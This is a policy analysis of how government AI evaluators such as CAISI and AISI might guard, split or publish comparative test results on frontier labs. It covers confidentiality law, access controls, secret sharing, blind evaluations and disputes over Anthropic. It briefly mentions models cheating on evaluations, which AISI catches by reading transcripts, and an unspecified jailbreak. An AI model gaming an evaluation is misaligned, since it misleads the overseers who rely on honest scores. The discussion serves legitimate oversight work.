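The export controls on Anthropic are the closest example, but the evidence suggests that a comparison did not prompt them. Reddie reports that officials acted on information from a researcher at Amazon, passed on by its chief executive, Andy Jassy. The researcher had apparently found a jailbreak for Fable 5, so the information concerned a single model.

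Other explanations have weaker sources. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it. When Hoefer wrote, the government had not published its letter to the company.

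In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. An evaluator might have settled the dispute by trying the same requests on both companies' models and publishing the results. If Anthropic was right, the public could have seen that the government had restricted one company for something a competitor's product could also do. If Anthropic was wrong, the controls would have been easier to defend.

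Anthropic also said that the US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Some officials may therefore already have had relevant evidence, but it is not known whether the people who imposed the controls looked at it. Officials could harm a company as much by ignoring a comparison that would have cleared it as by misusing one.

The other moves against Anthropic did not depend on test results. Burns lost his job, by most accounts, because of where he had worked, and the Pentagon acted after a dispute over contract terms. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports, without giving details, that a judge found the blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful. If that is correct, it shows the advantage of a public decision, since the company knew what the government had done and could challenge it in court. *Uncovering the Trump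 administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's summary of its lawsuit, cites the treatment of Anthropic as a reason not to trust the administration with secret decisions. That treatment is evidence that the administration is willing to punish a developer, which makes the argument more plausible, but it does not show that the government has used its test results to do so.

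The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no misuse has occurred, because the same secrecy would hide it. The secrecy is not evidence of misuse either, since officials who had treated every developer fairly could have left the same public record, with 60 withheld pages and no published criteria.

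## Guarding, splitting or publishing the picture

An institute that worries about leaks, racing, collusion or favouritism can guard the comparative picture, split it between several holders, or publish some of it. Each remedy reduces some of these dangers but leaves others unchanged or makes them worse.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves or worsens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Hacking, insider sales, leaks to rivals | Misuse by officials who may lawfully see the results | Slower work and harder recruitment |
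| Splitting | Loss of every lab's results at once | Small leaks become more frequent | Weaker comparisons and duplicated work |
| Publishing | Insider trading, hidden favouritism | Criminals learn which safeguards are weak, and rivals learn who is ahead | Developers may withdraw |

### What the law protects

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information learned at work, unless the law authorises it. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act covers anything related to a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, so it could plausibly cover a score that CAISI calculated itself.

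The Act has gaps, though. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories belong to CAISI's taskforce, and contractors employ the staff at most of them, so CAISI would need separate agreements with those people. The Act may not cover somebody who has left the government. A developer cannot sue a leaker under it, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the Act gives companies no right to sue. They can only ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information.

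A journalist or a rival can also ask for test results openly under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's exemption for commercial information (Exemption 4) may not cover a ranking that CAISI produced itself. In 2008 Bloomberg News asked the Federal Reserve for details of its emergency loans to banks. The Fed refused, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2010 because the Fed had created the information by making the loans, rather than obtaining it from anyone outside the government.

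A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, could close much of this gap. Federal law lets an agency protect the results of a CRADA for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. However, NIST described its 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, and it is unclear whether the renegotiated versions are CRADAs.

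AISI is a directorate of a government department, so its staff are civil servants and the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. The Act carries up to two years in prison for damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence and intelligence, and for disclosures that lead to crime. It has no category for commercial secrets. The Act would probably cover a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, but probably not the fact that one company's unreleased model writes better software than another's. The company with the weaker model would have to rely on its agreement with AISI and on the civil law of confidence.

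British freedom-of-information law protects scores better than American law. Section 43 of the 2000 Act covers any information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, whoever produced it. But officials must weigh that harm against the public interest, and a tribunal could decide that hospitals and schools should know which chatbot has weak safeguards.

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief can take, but if officials applied the rule to old test results, they could no longer measure progress. AISI's estimate of how fast cyber skills are growing, for example, depends on results from several years of models.

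All these laws work mainly by threatening punishment after a violation. The Richmond Fed examiner and the FDA chemist both traded on inside information for years despite the risk of prison. The laws also do little to restrain an agency head who has lawful access to the results.

### Teams, logs and rules for staff

An institute can reduce the number of people who could leak the full comparison. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". An institute might similarly assign a separate testing team to each developer, let each team see only that developer's results, and let a small central group see all the scores.

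Suppose an institute has 50 staff, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking whatever they can see. If everyone can see the ranking, the chance that somebody leaks it is about 4.9% a year. If only five people can see it, the chance falls to 0.5%. Separate teams would give much less protection against hackers who took over the institute's whole network.

Separate testing teams also make the comparison worse. Bank examiners differ in how tough they are, and five testing teams would too. One team might spend two weeks improving the software around its model while another spent two days. The central group could set common rules, but to check that the teams had followed them it would need access to the details, which would bring back part of the risk.

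Access logs record who opened which file, so they can show, for instance, that somebody on lab A's team has been reading lab C's results. But somebody has to read the logs, and the hackers who broke into the bank regulator went unnoticed for about 21 months. Logs could also help against misuse by the government. If every request for a company's results had to be in writing, an informal request from a White House office would leave a trace. An institute's superiors could still order it to ignore or delete its own records, so an outside auditor would need a copy.

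Disclosure forms did not stop the two insider traders at the regulators, because both men lied on the forms. The Securities and Exchange Commission deals with this by making its staff clear trades in advance and have their brokers send it duplicate statements. An AI institute would also have to cover private stakes in developers, shares in chip makers, and prediction markets where people bet on which company will have the best model.

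Limits on moving to a lab are harder to get right. US law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving, and the penalties include a fine of up to $250,000. British rules let departments delay or restrict a former official's new job, for up to two years if the official was senior, but the rules have little legal force. Most of what an AI evaluator knew about scores would be out of date before a one-year ban ended, because open-weight models match the leading closed models within about seven months. The ban would cover a smaller share of the useful life of the test questions and attack methods.

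Such a ban would make recruitment harder. AISI already pays less than the private sector, and researchers may turn down a job that bars them from working at the leading companies for a year after they leave. The institute could pay departing staff during the ban, which would probably cost less than a leak.

### Tests that return only a score

Technology can let an evaluator test a model without showing the developer the test or the evaluator the model. In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will research ways to evaluate AI when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential. OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing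 or copying it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a related pilot by Google DeepMind, which used "cryptographically secure environments" to build trust in private benchmarks. In a common design for such environments, the developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, both encrypted, into a sealed part of a computer. The hardware gives each side proof of which program is running there. The program runs the test and releases the score, and neither side sees what the other loaded.

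This would have prevented the leak to KPMG, because no employee could have taken the questions to a firm. It would also let evaluators test models whose weights the developers refuse to share. But the comparative picture consists largely of scores, and the evaluator still receives those from a sealed test. The evaluator also loses the records of what the model did. AISI's staff read those records to catch cheating, which moved lab A from second place to first in the earlier example.

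In July 2026 NIST opened a simpler blind-testing programme, which keeps its data sealed and tells each developer how its model compares with others on the same measures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. It starts with models that read images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Telling developers where they stand is less risky in these areas than it would be for hacking skills or unreleased flagship models.

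### The arithmetic of splitting

The other way to limit the damage from a breach is to split the picture among several bodies. The earlier hacking example compared one institute with five bodies. The table below adds a third arrangement, in which two institutes each hold a full copy. It assumes that each holder has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year.

| Arrangement | Chance that some results leak | Chance that the full comparison leaks | Who can compare the labs |
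|---|---|---|---|
| One holder with all five labs | 5% | 5% | The holder |
| Two holders, each with all five | 9.75% | 9.75% | Both holders |
| Five holders with one lab each | 22.6% | About 1 in 3.2 million | Nobody |

If two holders each have a full copy and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it safe, the chance that neither copy is stolen is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Each additional full copy raises the risk of theft. If ten agencies on CAISI's taskforce each kept one, the chance of at least one copy being stolen would be about 40%.

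Giving each lab its own evaluator almost removes the danger of a complete loss, but it also removes the comparison between labs. The 1 in 3.2 million figure for that danger would be far too low if the five evaluators shared software with the same flaw.

A second full copy does let two institutes check each other's results, and if one loses a developer's cooperation, the other may keep it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an international network of government evaluators, which now has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. If separate institutes used the same methods, they could compare results when they needed to without keeping them all in one place.

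Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for splitting results while still being able to compute an answer from them. It splits each lab's score into two random-looking numbers that add up to the score, and each number goes to a different holder. The shares for the four labs that scored 72, 64, 61 and 47 might be as follows.

| Lab | First holder's number | Second holder's number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | −440 |
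| B | 187 | −123 |
| C | −350 | 411 |
| D | 906 | −859 |
| Total | 1,255 | −1,011 |

Neither holder can tell anything about lab A from its own column. The two totals add up to 244, which gives the correct mean of 61. A thief would have to breach both holders to learn the scores. If each has a 5% risk of being breached, the chance that both are is 0.25%. A sealed test could create the shares itself, so nobody would ever see the scores.

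The holders would have to choose their questions in advance. They could learn the mean or, with more work, how many labs share a flaw, but they could not browse the results and notice something unexpected. Each lab could still work out its rivals' average from the mean. It is unclear whether any AI evaluator has tried this method on rival labs' scores.

### Who else can compare labs

Even if a government guarded its own picture perfectly, the danger would remain, because private evaluators hold one too. METR probably has the widest private view of unreleased models. For its pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry, as its *Frontier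 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains. It had set out this design in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

That is deeper access than AISI usually gets, but METR gave up some candour to get it. It let companies withdraw unannounced and redact information about themselves, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with them affected these choices. METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts free model access from developers.

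In November 2026 OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its internal systems. Depending on the task, they can see material such as source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include an on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which are the kinds of safeguards a government institute also needs.

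Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the assessors appear to have got less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which staff Apollo can interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion.

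If these firms got employee-level access at several labs, they would hold a more sensitive picture than any government does, including how rivals build their models as well as how the models score. A private tester can also spread its own errors. ITPro has traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular.

Companies can also compare labs by testing models they can already use. Scale AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models got about half the questions right and the best got about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Such results are useful to regulators but reveal little about any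 lab's future products.

### How AISI lost developers

A government's comparative picture can also shrink. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without AISI having tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States.

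On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later withheld the records of the American testing framework. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies". According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which relays Politico's account, the companies had to choose between refusing AISI and annoying the White House.

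The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1, or whether the same American policy was the reason it had not received the model earlier. The official told Politico that the policy was to test every new frontier model in America first, which suggests that it was the reason. But British officials cited by the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

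AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's newest Mythos model, which distorted its comparison and may have made OpenAI look further ahead than it was. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that De Zoete assured the committee that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Those models are enough to show how fast the frontier is moving, but ranking the companies requires testing each one's best model.

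The episode also weakens the case for having two government institutes back each other up. The breach arithmetic depends on holders being independent, but the institutes' access to the models was not, because one government could ask its companies to stop cooperating with the other. American agencies still had the models, but CAISI had largely stopped publishing its results by then, so the British public could not turn to it for what their own institute had lost.

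### The case for publishing names

Publishing the picture removes the reason to steal it, because nobody can trade on a ranking that everybody has read, or sell it to a rival. Publication also makes favouritism easier to detect. If the government had published that lab B scored 64 and lab C scored 61 against a threshold of 63, B could see why it faced a delay and C didn't, and could ask who chose the threshold.

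The American government already publishes comparative safety tests for cars. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI models' safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The parallel has limits, since publishing an AI model's poor results could show criminals which model to misuse, a risk that crash ratings do not carry. The government also does not need a carmaker's consent to test a car that is on sale.

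AISI left company names out of its Trends Report, but in 2026 it published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by name. OpenAI still gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before release. In December AISI named GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as the first models to break into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This limited evidence suggests that a developer will tolerate being named for capability, which also advertises its product. It would probably object more to being named as the easiest to misuse.

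The Zero Energy results also show how easily a published figure can mislead. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in just over five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The network had no human defenders and lacked one of Windows' standard protections, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, more computing power or human help might have made the models more successful. People would probably cite a league table without these qualifications.

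Publishing results on safeguards does the most harm to security. An evaluator could reduce the harm by waiting until the developer has fixed the weakness, as security researchers do with software. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, ordinarily gives companies 90 days to fix one. Waiting works less well for AI, because a company that blocks one method of attack may still have the weakest product, and criminals would still learn which product that is.

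The timing of publication affects racing and collusion too. If an evaluator published each score only when the model was released, rivals would learn little that they could not find out by testing the model themselves, and the public would wait a few months at most.

The greatest drawback is that developers might refuse to take part. Suppose five labs' safeguards score 80, 75, 70, 65 and 30, an average of 64. If the weakest lab withdraws to avoid embarrassment, the published average rises to 72.5, and the industry appears safer although no lab's safeguards have improved. An evaluator could discourage this by naming companies that refuse. De Zoete did something similar for Mythos 5.1 by confirming to Parliament in a letter that AISI had not had access. In the European Union, the Commission could instead require the company to cooperate.

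Publishing only the government's rules, including a policy on retests, would avoid most of these costs, since rules reveal no company's results.

### An assessor between developers and agencies

The government can get some of the benefits of outside checking without publishing anything classified. The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors for the secret tests under Executive Order 14409. The assessors would give the NSA director the outside check that the order lacks, and security-cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, a programme in which American agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessment.

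The assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profits run for the government. The proposal names the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. According to the proposal, the extra step would take time and money, but a manageable amount, because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

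NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the government's cyber-security agency. This would let companies see why the government had accepted or rejected them.

An assessor with every developer's results could notice favouritism that a single developer cannot see, such as giving lab C a second test but not lab B. It could also catch honest mistakes in the benchmark. But if it kept its own complete copy of the results, the chance of a breach in the earlier example would rise from 5% to 9.75%. It could avoid this by inspecting the results at the agency and keeping no copy, as bank regulators now do with some of the most sensitive material.

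These centres may be independent of developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has already penalised Anthropic. An assessor that found bias against Anthropic would have to report it to its own sponsor. The safeguard would be stronger if the assessor also had to report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees or to GAO, whose staff can read classified documents and do not work for the president.
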